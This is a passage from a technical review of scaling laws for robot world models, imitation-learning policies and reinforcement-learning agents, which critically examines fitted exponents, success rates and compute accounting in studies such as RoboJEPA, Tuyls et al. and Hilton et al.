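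Repeated data may also have shaped the curve. One appendix describes the runs as single-epoch, with each example used once, but the paper's conclusion says the models made multiple passes over the data. The training figures support multiple passes. At five frames per second, 300,000 steps of 512 clips, each 16 frames long, come to more than 130,000 hours, about twenty times the recorded robot activity. The team believes that the fits are close to the limit of what this data can provide and that more varied recordings would help more than additional parameters.

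### Whether a lower error gives better plans

animajumdar argues in *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* that the loss a JEPA minimises doesn't necessarily correlate with task performance. Video models at least produce images that people and other programs can inspect, while an error in feature space may concern something important or trivial.

*RoboJEPA* reports that prediction error and planning success are "strongly correlated" but gives no correlation coefficient. *VIScore* proposes a score for predicting the planning success of such models and reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between that score and success rate. The score accounts for the encoder, the predictor, the planner and how much inaccuracy the task tolerates. RoboJEPA's prediction error directly measures only the predictor, so it would be most likely to correlate strongly with planning success where the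 other three factors stay the same, as they largely do within each RoboJEPA task.

The team tested the link on four tasks in simulated kitchens that were not in the training data. Two of the tasks require only moving towards the goal at every step. Models began to move the arm reliably to a target position at around 10^20 FLOPs, and at around 3×10^20 they began to do so while holding an object. Larger models overtook smaller ones as compute increased, much as they did on prediction error.

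This pattern did not hold when the team put an appliance between the arm and its target, forcing the planner to find a way around it. Reward still rose somewhat with compute, but smaller models often beat larger ones, and a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with 1 billion. The prediction error of these same models had followed the second-order law, so models that predicted better did not always plan better. Guo and colleagues found something similar with the Rubik's Cube.

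The team's explanation is that the models had learned to continue from their own output for only two steps, while the planner planned five steps ahead. They repeated the final phase of training with ten-step sequences and some higher-resolution images. Each step of this phase used about three times as much compute at the largest size, but above roughly 10^21 FLOPs it gave a lower prediction error for the same total compute. Reward on the obstacle task now followed compute closely, starting to rise at about 10^21 FLOPs and levelling off near 10^22. Models below 300 million parameters stayed at about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to an arm on the wrong side of the appliance.

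The new training method also lowered the fitted law's floor, the "irreducible" error E, without any new recordings. E therefore depended partly on the training method, and its first fitted value was not the limit of what the data allowed.

The hardest simulated task was to push a bag of flour 10 to 15 centimetres across a counter. No model succeeded until training compute reached about 10^22 FLOPs, and only the models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained with that much. An attempt counted as a success if the object moved towards its target, even if it didn't reach it. The abrupt start may reflect the scoring, since a model that steadily improves at positioning the gripper gets no credit until it moves the bag.

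For these planning results, the team fitted curves to the best checkpoints but did not hold out larger models to test the forecasts. They also chose by hand, for each task, how far below the trend a checkpoint could fall before they excluded it. The evidence that planning improves is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves predictably.

### Success rates on a real arm

The team then used the models to control a real Franka arm with two cameras. The protocol specifies 30 episodes per model and task, always using the checkpoint trained with the most compute for that model size. The table gives success rates in per cent.

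| Parameters | Grasp | Object Lift | Pick and Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30 | 2 | 17 |
| 50 million | 30 | 8 | 13 |
| 100 million | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 300 million | 37 | 18 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| 2 billion | 43 | 40 | 31 |
| 4 billion | 60 | 30 | 21 |
| 8 billion | 67 | 50 | 27 |

Grasping clearly improved with scale. The smallest model succeeded in 9 of 30 episodes (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 48 per cent) and the largest in 20 (49 to 81 per cent), and the intervals don't overlap. Object Lift improved even more, but its success percentages are all multiples of two, which fits 50 episodes per model but not the stated 30. In Pick and Place, the smallest and largest models differed by three episodes out of 30, which could easily be chance.

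The trend in Object Lift is less clear when partial completion earns credit, and the model with 100 million parameters scored highest, at 72 per cent. The team observed that small models approached objects smoothly but often opened the gripper by accident, and only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed until the task was done. This would explain why small models could make good progress in Object Lift and still fail.

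For comparison, the team ran π0.5, a policy trained on demonstrations that takes text instructions instead of a goal image. It succeeded in 53 per cent of Pick and Place episodes, about twice the rate of the largest RoboJEPA model, but in no Object Lift episodes. The team suggests that "lift" is a rare instruction in π0.5's training data. The two systems also differed in their training and control methods, so the comparison does little to show the value of world models themselves.

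The real-arm results link success to model size, and only indirectly to prediction error. The team measured error on recordings from the DROID dataset, not in the laboratory where the arm ran, and that laboratory's external camera was a different make from those in the standard DROID setup. Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) point out in *AdaJEPA* that planning can fail when conditions differ from those in training and the model's predictions become inaccurate. To address this, they keep adapting the model while the robot works. A law fitted to average error on recordings doesn't predict how large this problem will be in a new room.

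### How much depends on the encoder

RoboJEPA first used the older V-JEPA 2 encoder and showed no predictable scaling. Beyond a certain size the predictor often collapsed, and adding data often made training unstable or caused it to diverge. Scaling became regular only after a switch to V-JEPA 2.1, though the robots, recordings and general approach stayed much the same.

The team suspects the difference lies in how well the encoders describe individual parts of an image. In published tests the two are almost equal at recognising actions, with 77.3 and 77.7 per cent accuracy on one benchmark. The newer encoder is far better at labelling the objects in each region, scoring 47.9 against 24.4, and its error in estimating depth is less than half as large. But it scores lower on a test of intuitive physics, with 58.8 against 66.0 per cent. If the team is right, a robot's world model benefits more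 from precise information about where things are than from features that reflect physical plausibility.

This is a hypothesis, since the comparison was not controlled. The newer encoder has about twice as many parameters and was trained differently, and the team did not publish scaling curves for the older encoder. The predictor's design can also cause instability. The team found one normalisation step particularly important for stable training at scale, but did not report whether the final recipe also works with the older encoder.

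Even so, the failure is evidence that the scaling law depends on the encoder, not only on the task of predicting a robot's surroundings. If it depended only on the task, changing the encoder might alter the constants, but predictions should still improve regularly with scale. The choice of encoder affected whether the team could obtain a law at all, whereas the tokenizer in the gameplay models changed the allocation exponent. The floor E can't be compared between encoders, just as loss per token can't be compared between tokenizers.

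The encoder also affects the compute axis. Each training step passes about 3.7 million image patches through it. At two operations per parameter per patch, an encoder with 2 billion parameters needs about 1.5×10^16 FLOPs, but the study's total for a training step of the smallest model is only 1.56×10^15, so its compute figures must leave the encoder out. Including it would multiply the smallest model's compute by about ten and add only 5 per cent to the largest model's, which would change the shape of the curve from which the team estimated the slope.

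## Policies trained to imitate recorded behaviour

A policy trained by behaviour cloning acts directly, whereas a robot that plans with a world model has to compare thousands of possible futures before it moves. Because the policy's training resembles language modelling, a power law for its loss would be unsurprising. Developers care more about whether the policy scores well or finishes its task than about its loss. One group has fitted scaling laws to both loss and score for imitation in games, using the same models.

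### Cloning experts in Atari and NetHack

In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games*, Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues (2023) trained models to imitate experts in eight Atari games and in NetHack, a dungeon game whose levels change with every play. The team trained the Atari experts by reinforcement learning and recorded about a billion steps from each. The NetHack expert was AutoAscend, a program that follows hand-written rules, so the team could easily generate new recordings. Compute budgets ranged from 10^14 to 5×10^18 FLOPs. At each budget, loss plotted against model size formed a clear parabola.

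The team then had every model play, 100 times in Atari and 1,000 times in NetHack, and drew the same profiles for mean episode return. For NetHack, the allocation exponent was 0.61 for minimising loss and 0.51 for maximising return. An earlier version of the study, which used LSTMs (an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step), shows how uncertain such values are. Its data exponents imply an allocation exponent of 0.57 for loss, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.64, and 0.35 for return, with an interval of 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the later estimate of 0.51.

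Tuyls and colleagues also used a parametric fit, with a different formula from Hoffmann's. Writing n for log N and d for log D, it is

log L = b₀ + b₁n + b₂d + b₃n² + b₄nd + b₅d²

Since C = 6ND, d equals log(C/6) − n. Substituting this makes log L a parabola in n, with its minimum at

n = a·log(C/6) + constant, where a = (2b₅ − b₄)/(2b₃ − 2b₄ + 2b₅)

The formula therefore assumes that the best model size follows a power law, and the data determine only the exponent. For the LSTM runs, the fitted exponent was 0.48, with an interval of 0.47 to 0.49, just outside the interval from the isoFLOP profiles. The narrow interval accounts for noise around the formula but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

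### Predicting the loss and score of larger agents

For the best models at each budget, return followed a power law in loss:

R ∝ L^δ

The exponent δ is negative, so return rises as loss falls. Because the lowest loss is a power of compute, a developer can start with a target score and calculate the loss it requires, then the compute, then the model size and data.

The early version of the study used its profiles to estimate that matching AutoAscend's average score of about 10,000 would take 43 million parameters and 144 billion samples, where a sample is one step of recorded play. The team trained a model with 30 million parameters on 115 billion samples, sizes it had chosen from earlier fits. The model outscored previous neural agents by a factor of 1.5 but did not reach 10,000. This shortfall does not refute the law, because training used only a little over half the forecast compute, but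 the team acknowledged that errors in the exponents could have grown large when extrapolated so far.

The final version instead fixed the amount of data and trained a model of the size that the laws gave for it. The compute figures below follow from C = 6ND.

| Quantity predicted | Samples | Parameters | Compute (FLOPs) | Multiple of the largest fitted budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 40 billion | 138 million | 3.3×10^19 | 6.6 |
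| Return | 40 billion | 32 million | 7.7×10^18 | 1.5 |
| Return | 55 billion | 45 million | 1.5×10^19 | 3.0 |

Tuyls and colleagues report that the loss matched the prediction "almost perfectly" and that both return models scored somewhat higher than predicted. The match in loss is less impressive than it sounds because the test models used a learning rate that fell gradually during training, which the team had found to work better than the constant rate used for the fits. With the constant rate, the large model would probably have finished above the predicted loss.

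The table also shows that, with 40 billion samples, the law for loss gives a model four times as large as the law for return. Some of that gap arises because the larger model also uses more compute. At 7.7×10^18 FLOPs, the law for loss would give about 57 million parameters, less than twice the 32 million that the law for return gives.

### The demonstrator's score as a ceiling

The relation R ∝ L^δ must break down as the loss approaches zero, because it implies unlimited return there, while a perfect copy of the demonstrator scores only what the demonstrator scores. In Atari, return followed the power law up to the expert's average and then levelled off, as expected, except in Space Invaders, where the largest budget was too small to match the expert. The expert's skill affected the height of this ceiling, but a power law appeared below it regardless of skill.

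In NetHack, the best cloned agent scored 7,784 when playing a fixed character, a human monk. AutoAscend's recordings average 17,274 with that character, and Tuyls and colleagues expect the cloned agents' return to level off well below that. They suspect that the policy lacks information AutoAscend uses. AutoAscend keeps track of earlier events in the game, and the cloned policy's loss kept improving considerably until it could look back over about 4,096 steps. Giving the policy the character's inventory, which earlier studies had left out, lowered the loss further. The return a cloned policy can reach therefore depends on what it can observe as well as on the demonstrator's skill.

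Human players average about 127,000 across all characters, roughly seven times AutoAscend's score as a monk. A law fitted to imitations of AutoAscend describes how agents approach a weak player's score, and extending it to 127,000 would be meaningless however well it fitted. Better demonstrations or further learning by trial and error could raise the limit. One agent that other researchers trained by imitation and then improved with reinforcement learning scored 10,588 in the same setting, although that is also below AutoAscend's average.

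Tuyls and colleagues limited their claim to games with fairly dense rewards. Behaviour cloning doesn't use rewards during training, but their frequency affects whether return can track learning. If points come often, small improvements in play raise the score. In a game that gives points only after a long sequence of correct moves, a policy could imitate the expert better and better while its score stayed at zero. The team left out Montezuma's Revenge for this reason. They don't claim that dense rewards guarantee a smooth law. They also briefly tried the same analysis on agents that learned NetHack by reinforcement learning, with one run per point.

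### How the image input changes the best model size

Pearce and colleagues trained policies to imitate human players, using the same *Bleeding Edge* recordings as for their world models. They compared two ways of giving the policy an image. In one, the transformer receives 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens per frame. In the other, a small convolutional network turns each image into one embedding (a list of numbers), which is the transformer's only input for that frame.

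| Model | Allocation exponent, frontier method | Allocation exponent, parametric fit |
|---|---|---|
| World model, 540 image tokens | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Policy, 540 image tokens | – | 0.32 |
| Policy, one embedding per image | 0.66 | 0.47 |

Pearce and colleagues could not apply the frontier method to the tokenized policies because most of them were still improving when training ended. The usual comparison of 0.32 with 0.66 therefore compares an exponent from the parametric fit with one from the frontier method. Under the parametric fit alone, changing the image input raises the exponent from 0.32 to 0.47, about half the increase in the usual comparison. The value of 0.32 is also hard to reconcile with the optimal sizes they give for this policy, 2 million parameters at 10^18 FLOPs and 11 million at 10^19. Those sizes differ by a factor of 5.5, but an exponent of 0.32 implies a factor of 2.1.

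The evidence is clearer that the tokenized policy needs a smaller model than the world model, whose best sizes at these budgets were about ten times as large. Pearce and colleagues give two reasons. First, the policy gets much less feedback, because its loss covers only the 16 action tokens, or 3 per cent of the 556 tokens in each frame, while the world model's loss covers the other 97 per cent. The transformer processes all 556 in both cases, so compute per frame is the same. Second, the action labels are coarse. An image token may stand for a particular colour and texture found in one part of one map, but the same forward push of the stick is recorded whether the player is chasing an enemy, fleeing from one or heading for a checkpoint.

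When there is less to learn from each frame, a small model keeps improving for longer, and a larger one does better only at a higher compute budget. This explains why the best size is smaller but not why it grows more slowly. To test the effect on the exponent, the team trained small transformers to predict characters in Shakespeare's text. When the loss covered all 16 characters in each passage, the exponent was 0.63. The team then limited the loss to the last character and randomly sorted the 128 possible characters into two classes, so that the model had to predict only the class. The exponent fell to 0.15. This drop of 0.48 is close to the drop of 0.46 from the world model to the policy when both use the parametric fit. The experiment makes the explanation plausible, but the models had at most 17 million parameters and the text has nothing like a player's changing goals.

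Both policies learn from the same coarse labels, so the difference between them comes from how much computation each uses per action. The tokenized policy processes 556 inputs for every action, while the other processes one. With 1 million parameters, the tokenized policy uses about 10^9 operations per action, compared with 2×10^6 for the other. It can therefore represent a more complicated rule with the same number of parameters, and its size limits its performance only when there is far more data.

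Another drawback of the single-embedding design is that it gets far fewer training inputs from the same recordings. One pass over the 8.6 years of play yields 1.63 billion inputs, compared with 906 billion for the tokenized policy. Training a 50-million-parameter single-embedding policy for four passes would use about 2×10^18 FLOPs, and training it for longer would repeat the recordings more often than the law assumes.

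### Whether loss can stand in for performance

Pearce and colleagues fitted their laws only to loss. To support this choice, they took pairs of loss and return from the figures of Tuyls and colleagues and found a correlation stronger than −0.94 in every game they examined. Earlier researchers had reported only weak links between validation loss and performance. Pearce and colleagues attribute the weak links to small, fixed datasets, on which models train repeatedly and a little overfitting may help performance. They expect the problem to disappear when the model rarely sees the same example twice.

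The re-analysis covers simple games and skilled demonstrators who always followed the same policy. *Bleeding Edge* players differ in skill, and a model that predicts them well must also predict their mistakes, so a lower loss might mean a more accurate copy of mediocre play. Like the correlation between loss and video quality, the correlation here doesn't isolate models of different sizes at the same budget.

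Results from real robots are more mixed. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 trials on a robot arm. Testers scored each stage of a task without knowing which policy was in control. The team also measured the mean squared error between the policy's actions and a person's. This error had a correlation of −0.98 with the score in one set of water-pouring experiments, but only −0.73 in another. Of two ways of adapting the pretrained vision network, the one with the lower error (0.0049 against 0.006) had the worse score (0.72 against 0.90).

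These policies made 75 to 800 passes over their training data, so the results don't contradict Pearce and colleagues' argument, which is about unrepeated data. But they limit how far that argument applies to robotics, where demonstrations are expensive and repeated passes are common.

### Data laws for robot policies

Lin and colleagues varied the number of environments and objects in the demonstrations and tested each policy in new environments, with new objects, or both. The gap between the policy's score and the maximum of 1 fell approximately as a power of the number of training environments, objects, or environment-object pairs. They predicted that a policy for placing a computer mouse on its pad would score 0.99 if trained on 1,191 environment-object pairs.

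That figure comes from a straight line fitted to six points on logarithmic axes. Refitting the published scores gives 1 − S = 1.26·M^(−0.68), where S is the score and M is the number of pairs.

| Pairs (M) | Gap to a perfect score, measured | Gap according to the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

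The measured gap is below the fitted line at both ends and above it in between, so the slope steepens as pairs are added. The first fitted value is above 1, which is impossible for this gap. If the gap kept shrinking as fast as it did between 16 and 32 pairs, about 140 pairs would be enough to reach a score of 0.99. But if some errors remain no matter how many places the data cover, no number of pairs would be enough. Lin and colleagues left out a term for irreducible error because six points were too few to fit a third parameter, and they did not test the prediction.

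The number of demonstrations mattered much less than their variety. With 16 environments and 64 objects fixed, the pouring policy scored 0.76 when trained on 200 demonstrations and 0.73 when trained on 6,400. A scaling law in D, the amount of data as counted in language-model research, would not have captured the improvement from new environments. Based on this finding, Lin and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environments for two new tasks, and the policies succeeded in 87.5 and 90 per cent of trials in unfamiliar environments. Enlarging the vision network raised the pouring score from 0.66 to 0.90, but enlarging the network that generates actions brought no benefit.

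Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, looked for a broader pattern across 327 papers. For each experiment, they fitted the error rate (the percentage of failed attempts) as a power law plus a constant. The average exponent was −0.276 for data, −0.246 for model size and −0.141 for compute, though the compute figure comes from a single paper. The data exponent averaged −0.389 on tasks seen in training and −0.155 on unseen tasks. If the constant is ignored, halving the error takes about 6 times as much data on seen tasks and nearly 90 times as much on unseen ones.

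The individual fits are weak evidence for power laws. Sartor and Thompson accepted experiments with as few as three data points, and a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through three points almost regardless of the true relation. They also averaged only exponents between −1 and 0, which excludes cases where more resources made the robot worse. When they describe language models as improving more slowly, they compare exponents for failed attempts with exponents for cross-entropy, which is a different quantity. Lin and colleagues' steeper exponents, from −0.446 to −0.844, are not directly comparable with Sartor and Thompson's either, because Lin and colleagues count environments and objects rather than demonstrations.

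### Fits and company claims from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies fit several different formulas. *Mind to Hand* (2025) treats model size as fixed, on the grounds that the task or an existing foundation model usually determines it. This reduces Hoffmann's formula to L(D) = E + B/D^β, and the predicted losses closely match the observed ones in a plot. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that the failure rate falls as a power of the number of demonstrations in three tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking blocks. The data needed for a given success rate depend on the required precision P in another way:

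log N = A/(P − c) + B

Here N is the number of demonstrations and A, B and c are constants, with the same c for every success rate within a task. The fits have R² values above 0.97. A developer who extrapolated the data law from a loose assembly task to a tight one could badly misjudge how many demonstrations the tight one needs. All the demonstrations came from programs, which were scripted for two tasks and trained by reinforcement learning for the third, so the constants may differ for human demonstrators.

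*Motus2* (2026) pre-trains a policy on video of people using their hands, filmed from their own viewpoint by paired cameras they wear. The error in predicting hand movements falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data, from 2,000 to 20,000 hours. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because the error would eventually become negative. Four points over a tenfold range are too few to distinguish it from a power law with a floor.

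Company reports make broader claims with less evidence. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, presents a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of robot data, but its data-scaling experiments used at most about 20,000 hours. Action error on held-out recordings fell with more data, and a model with 10 billion parameters had lower error than those with 2 and 5 billion. With an eighth or a quarter of the data, the error eventually rose again during training, a sign of overfitting, so those runs fall outside the conditions that the language-model laws describe.

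*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports task success instead of prediction error for a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, which takes images and written instructions and outputs robot movements. Across 25 tasks, the success rate rose as pre-training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with broadly similar trends on three types of robot. The paper calls this trend a scaling law, but it is a weaker finding than a fitted formula that correctly predicts the success rate at a larger scale.

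## Reinforcement learning measured by the compute needed to match a score

Researchers can plot the cross-entropy loss of a policy trained by behaviour cloning against compute, but an agent that learns from its own rewards has only a score. Hilton and colleagues report that such an agent's performance also follows power laws when measured as intrinsic performance, the minimum compute needed to train a model to the same score.

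### Compute as the scale of performance

The intrinsic performance, I, of a policy is defined relative to a family of models that differ in size but share a training method. It is the least compute with which any model in the family reaches the same mean episode return as the policy, averaged over repeated runs. Suppose that one network needs 10^17 FLOPs to average 15 points in a game, a smaller one needs 6×10^16, and no other size needs less. Every policy that averages 15 points, including a human player's, then has an intrinsic performance of 6×10^16 FLOPs.

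Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance approximately follows

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

Here E is the number of environment interactions, not the irreducible loss, and N is the number of parameters. The other letters are positive constants. The two terms correspond to the size and data penalties in Hoffmann's formula. Performance follows a power law in model size when interactions are unlimited, and in the number of interactions when model size is unlimited.

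The allocation law follows by the same steps as Hoffmann's. With compute in units of parameters times interactions, C = NE, so E = C/N. The condition for the best model size is then

α_N·(N_c/N)^(α_N) = α_E·(E_c·N/C)^(α_E)

Solving for N gives

N ∝ C^(1/(1+α_N/α_E))

This is Hoffmann's allocation exponent in different notation. Intrinsic performance must equal compute on the compute-efficient frontier, which requires 1/β = 1/α_N + 1/α_E and fixes the product of N_c and E_c. Only α_N, α_E and N_c are then left to fit.

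In StarPilot's hard mode, for example, the constants are α_N = 0.453, α_E = 0.533, β = 0.245, N_c = 0.00455 and E_c = 13.1, so the allocation exponent is 1/(1 + 0.453/0.533), or 0.54. The networks use about 2,136 FLOPs per parameter per interaction, because they reuse parameters across the image and train on each interaction several times. A budget of 10^17 FLOPs is therefore 4.7×10^13 in units of parameters times interactions. For that budget, the law gives an optimal network of about 430,000 parameters, trained for 108 million interactions.

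A network with 1.24 million parameters, nearly three times the best size, can be trained on only 38 million interactions with the same budget. Its size term falls from 0.00024 to 0.00015, but its data term rises from 0.00021 to 0.00036. Solving for I gives about 5.8×10^16 FLOPs, so the oversized network should play only as well as an optimally sized network trained with 58 per cent of the compute.

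### What the definition guarantees and what the data show

On a plot of intrinsic performance against compute, the frontier is a straight line for every game, no matter how well agents learn it. The best agent trained with 10^17 FLOPs has an intrinsic performance of 10^17 FLOPs by definition, so the straight line is not evidence of a scaling law.

The evidence for the scaling formula comes from the learning curves of individual models. Hilton and colleagues looked for a single non-decreasing function f that converts return into intrinsic performance. With one model size, they could always have found such a function, because f can take whatever shape fits a steadily rising curve. But in the StarPilot experiments, the same f had to work for ten network widths, from about 19,000 parameters to 9.9 million. If two networks reach the same return, f must give them the same value, and the formula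 then determines how many more interactions the smaller one should have needed. The definition of intrinsic performance does not guarantee that these trade-offs between size and experience follow a formula with three free constants.

The team fitted f and the constants together. An optimisation program searched over values of α_N, α_E and N_c, and a second routine found the best non-decreasing f for each set of values. Before fitting, the team smoothed the learning curves and left out the start of training, where the law fits poorly. The plots show close agreement for the rest of training. Because everything was fitted together, f sometimes relies on the law itself, and the "least compute" for the best scores is an extrapolation. On hard StarPilot, for example, the highest intrinsic performance was about 2.3×10^18 FLOPs. Under the fitted law, the most efficient way to reach that score is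 to train a network of 2.4 million parameters for 460 million interactions, but every run stopped at 200 million.

The law can predict how models that nobody has trained would learn, but only up to scores that some model has already reached. Hilton and colleagues used it to estimate that an infinitely wide network would match their largest network's final score on hard StarPilot in about half the interactions. For a budget a hundred times larger, the law still gives a model size but not a score, because the function f ends at the best return observed.

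Intrinsic performance also depends on the reference family. If a better training method reaches the same scores with half the compute, the same agent's intrinsic performance halves when measured against the new family. Stretching the scale of returns doesn't affect the measure, but other changes to the rewards can. For example, a larger bonus for finishing a StarPilot level could put a cautious agent ahead of an aggressive one that previously had a higher average, and the best model size might also change.

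Another approach is to fit the uneven curve of scores directly. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed the broken power law, the kind of curve that the RoboJEPA team later tried. With one change of slope, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here y is the performance measure and x is the resource, such as compute. After subtracting the limit a from y, the slope on logarithmic axes is −c₀ well below d and −(c₀+c₁) well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. Unlike intrinsic performance, this formula can forecast a score. However, each additional bend adds three constants, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough bends the formula fits any smooth curve. They therefore judge it by how well it extrapolates, and it gave the best forecasts on 69 per cent of the image-classification tasks in one benchmark. If scores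 in a game jump suddenly beyond the largest training run, for example when agents start to finish levels, the earlier scores may contain no sign of the jump.

### Exponents in three domains

Hilton and colleagues tested the law on three kinds of task. The first used the games CoinRun, StarPilot and FruitBot, each in an easy and a hard mode. They come from Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels, and were chosen partly because their learning curves are less noisy than those of other Procgen games. The team trained three copies of each network on these games. The second task was a one-on-one version of Dota 2, a complex battle game, with networks ranging from 512 parameters to 134 million. These runs lasted between 13.6 and 82.6 billion interactions, with only one run per network size.

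The third was an artificial task built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. At each step the agent sees a random digit and names it, receiving a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An ordinary classifier could learn this without reinforcement learning. The task is useful because the team could change the horizon length, which is how far ahead the training method counts rewards, without changing the task.

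The table gives the fitted exponents for networks of different widths. The last column gives the best model size at 10^15 FLOPs, calculated from the published equations. This budget is within the fitted range in every row.

| Environment | α_N | α_E | Allocation exponent | Best size at 10^15 FLOPs (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy | 0.542 | 0.462 | 0.46 | 25,000 |
| CoinRun, hard | 0.759 | 0.576 | 0.43 | 51,000 |
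| StarPilot, easy | 0.318 | 0.604 | 0.65 | 37,000 |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.453 | 0.533 | 0.54 | 36,000 |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.527 | 0.350 | 0.40 | 24,000 |
| FruitBot, hard | 0.478 | 0.346 | 0.42 | 56,000 |
| Dota 2 | 0.186 | 0.593 | 0.76 | 4,700 |
| MNIST, horizon 1 | 0.263 | 1.050 | 0.80 | 1,800,000 |
| MNIST, horizon 256 | 0.358 | 0.681 | 0.66 | 575,000 |

The allocation exponents run from 0.40 to 0.65 in Procgen and from 0.66 to 0.80 across the MNIST horizons, and the Dota 2 exponent is about 0.76. The combined range includes both Kaplan's 0.73 and Hoffmann's 0.50. Hilton and colleagues suggest that careful measurement might give about 0.5 in every domain, but they consider their results inconclusive. They warn against relying on the exact values, partly because they did not tune a separate learning-rate schedule for each budget and some models were under-trained.

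The StarPilot results show how uncertain the values are. The game's two difficulty modes gave 0.65 and 0.54. Zheng and colleagues later obtained 0.44 from isoFLOP profiles of the same game, but they used a different training algorithm and measured model size in FLOPs per frame. With ten times the compute, the model should be 4.5 times as large under the highest value and 2.8 times as large under the lowest.

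The type of task affected the exponents more than the difficulty mode did. The task itself may not be responsible, since network design and training settings also differed between the domains and were mostly the same within each. Hilton and colleagues suggest that people call a game easy when a nearly perfect score takes little compute, even if the last few points take a great deal. Intrinsic performance doesn't depend on how points are spread along the way, which makes the lack of a clear effect from difficulty less surprising.

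Each agent learned a single game in a single mode, so the exponents do not describe agents that learn many tasks at once. Interconnects' *Scaling laws for robotics & RL*, a newsletter article published the day the study appeared, treats scaling in a single environment as relatively unimportant.

### How much training a model of a given size needs

The exponents in the table differ by a factor of two, but the best model sizes at 10^15 FLOPs differ by a factor of nearly 400. Dota 2 and MNIST with a horizon of 1 have similar exponents, 0.76 and 0.80, but a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on MNIST to be compute-efficient. In Henighan and colleagues' fits, a model needs about 20 times as much training on small images as on text.

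Hilton and colleagues write that training takes "around 2,000 times longer" on Dota 2 than on MNIST, but their constants give this ratio only for compute. With 100,000 parameters, efficient training takes about 69 billion interactions on Dota 2 and 11 million on MNIST, a ratio of roughly 6,000. The compute ratio is about a third of that because the Dota 2 network uses 8 FLOPs per parameter per interaction and the MNIST network uses about 24.

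This difference in FLOPs per parameter also complicates comparisons with language models. Hoffmann's law, extended below the budgets it was fitted on, gives a best size of 29 million parameters for a language model at 10^17 FLOPs, 67 times the best size for hard StarPilot. But a language model uses only about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, while the StarPilot networks use 2,136 per parameter per interaction. Matching the two on parameters times inputs instead of FLOPs reduces the language model to about 1.5 million parameters and the gap to a factor of 3.5, so most of the apparent difference between StarPilot and text comes from how many FLOPs the networks use per parameter.

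The same correction barely changes the result for Dota 2, where the network uses about as much compute per parameter in each forward pass as a language model does. At 10^17 FLOPs the best Dota 2 network has about 157,000 parameters, roughly 180 times fewer than the language model. Hilton and colleagues suspect that agents generally need more experience per parameter because rewards come long after the actions that earned them.

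### Why a longer horizon needs more data

Agents in these experiments learn by a policy gradient method, which makes an action more likely if the rewards that followed it were better than expected and less likely if they were worse. Some of those rewards may have had nothing to do with the action, so a single estimate of the right adjustment is noisy. Averaging over many interactions reduces the noise. If the variance of a single estimate doubles, the method needs twice as many interactions for an equally precise average.

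In the MNIST task, a label affects only the immediate reward, because the next digit is drawn at random whatever the agent answers. The training method doesn't use this fact, so it also credits the label with later rewards, multiplied by γ for the next step, γ² for the one after that, and so on. The team set γ = 1 − 2/(h+1), where h is the horizon length. At h = 1, γ is zero and only the immediate reward counts.

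Because the digits are independent, the later rewards add only noise. Each has the same variance, Var(r), multiplied by the square of its weight, so the added variance is

Var(r)·(γ² + γ⁴ + γ⁶ + …) = Var(r)·γ²/(1 − γ²) = Var(r)·(h + 1/h − 2)/4

This is zero at h = 1, about 3.5 times the variance of one reward at h = 16, and 63.5 times at h = 256. It grows almost in proportion to h once h exceeds a few steps. The task also has its own noise, which does not depend on the horizon. The total variance is therefore a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon, and the number of interactions needed to reach a given score should have the same form.

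To test this, Hilton and colleagues counted the interactions each network needed to label 99 per cent of digits correctly. The counts followed the predicted straight line closely at longer horizons, but less well at short horizons and for large networks. At very short horizons, agents needed fewer interactions as the horizon grew, which the theory rules out. The team suspects that poorly tuned settings caused this.

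The constant affects estimates of how much training longer tasks need. Suppose a task needs 10 million interactions plus 100,000 for each step of the horizon. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 only doubles the requirement, from about 10 million to 20 million. Lengthening it to 1,000 raises the requirement to 110 million, and beyond that it grows nearly in proportion to the horizon. A comment on *the effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, an Alignment Forum post about the study, likewise points out that training needs less compute than a simple proportional rule implies, but adds that rare rewards, which the experiment leaves out, could push the requirement back up.

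The theory predicts that, once the horizon is long enough, lengthening it further changes the allocation law's coefficient but not its exponent. Every model size would need proportionally more interactions, so each size would become the best choice at a larger compute budget. The measured exponent fell from 0.80 to 0.66 as the horizon grew, but the values at long horizons are probably too low because the larger networks had not trained long enough to reach the frontier.

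The MNIST results suggest that horizon length could contribute to the gap between tasks, but do not show that its effect is large enough to explain the gap. By the fitted constants, efficient training of a network with 100,000 parameters takes 11 million interactions at a horizon of 1 and 28 million at a horizon of 256. Making the horizon 256 times as long raised the requirement by a factor of only 2.5, whereas MNIST and Dota 2 differ by a factor of about 6,000.

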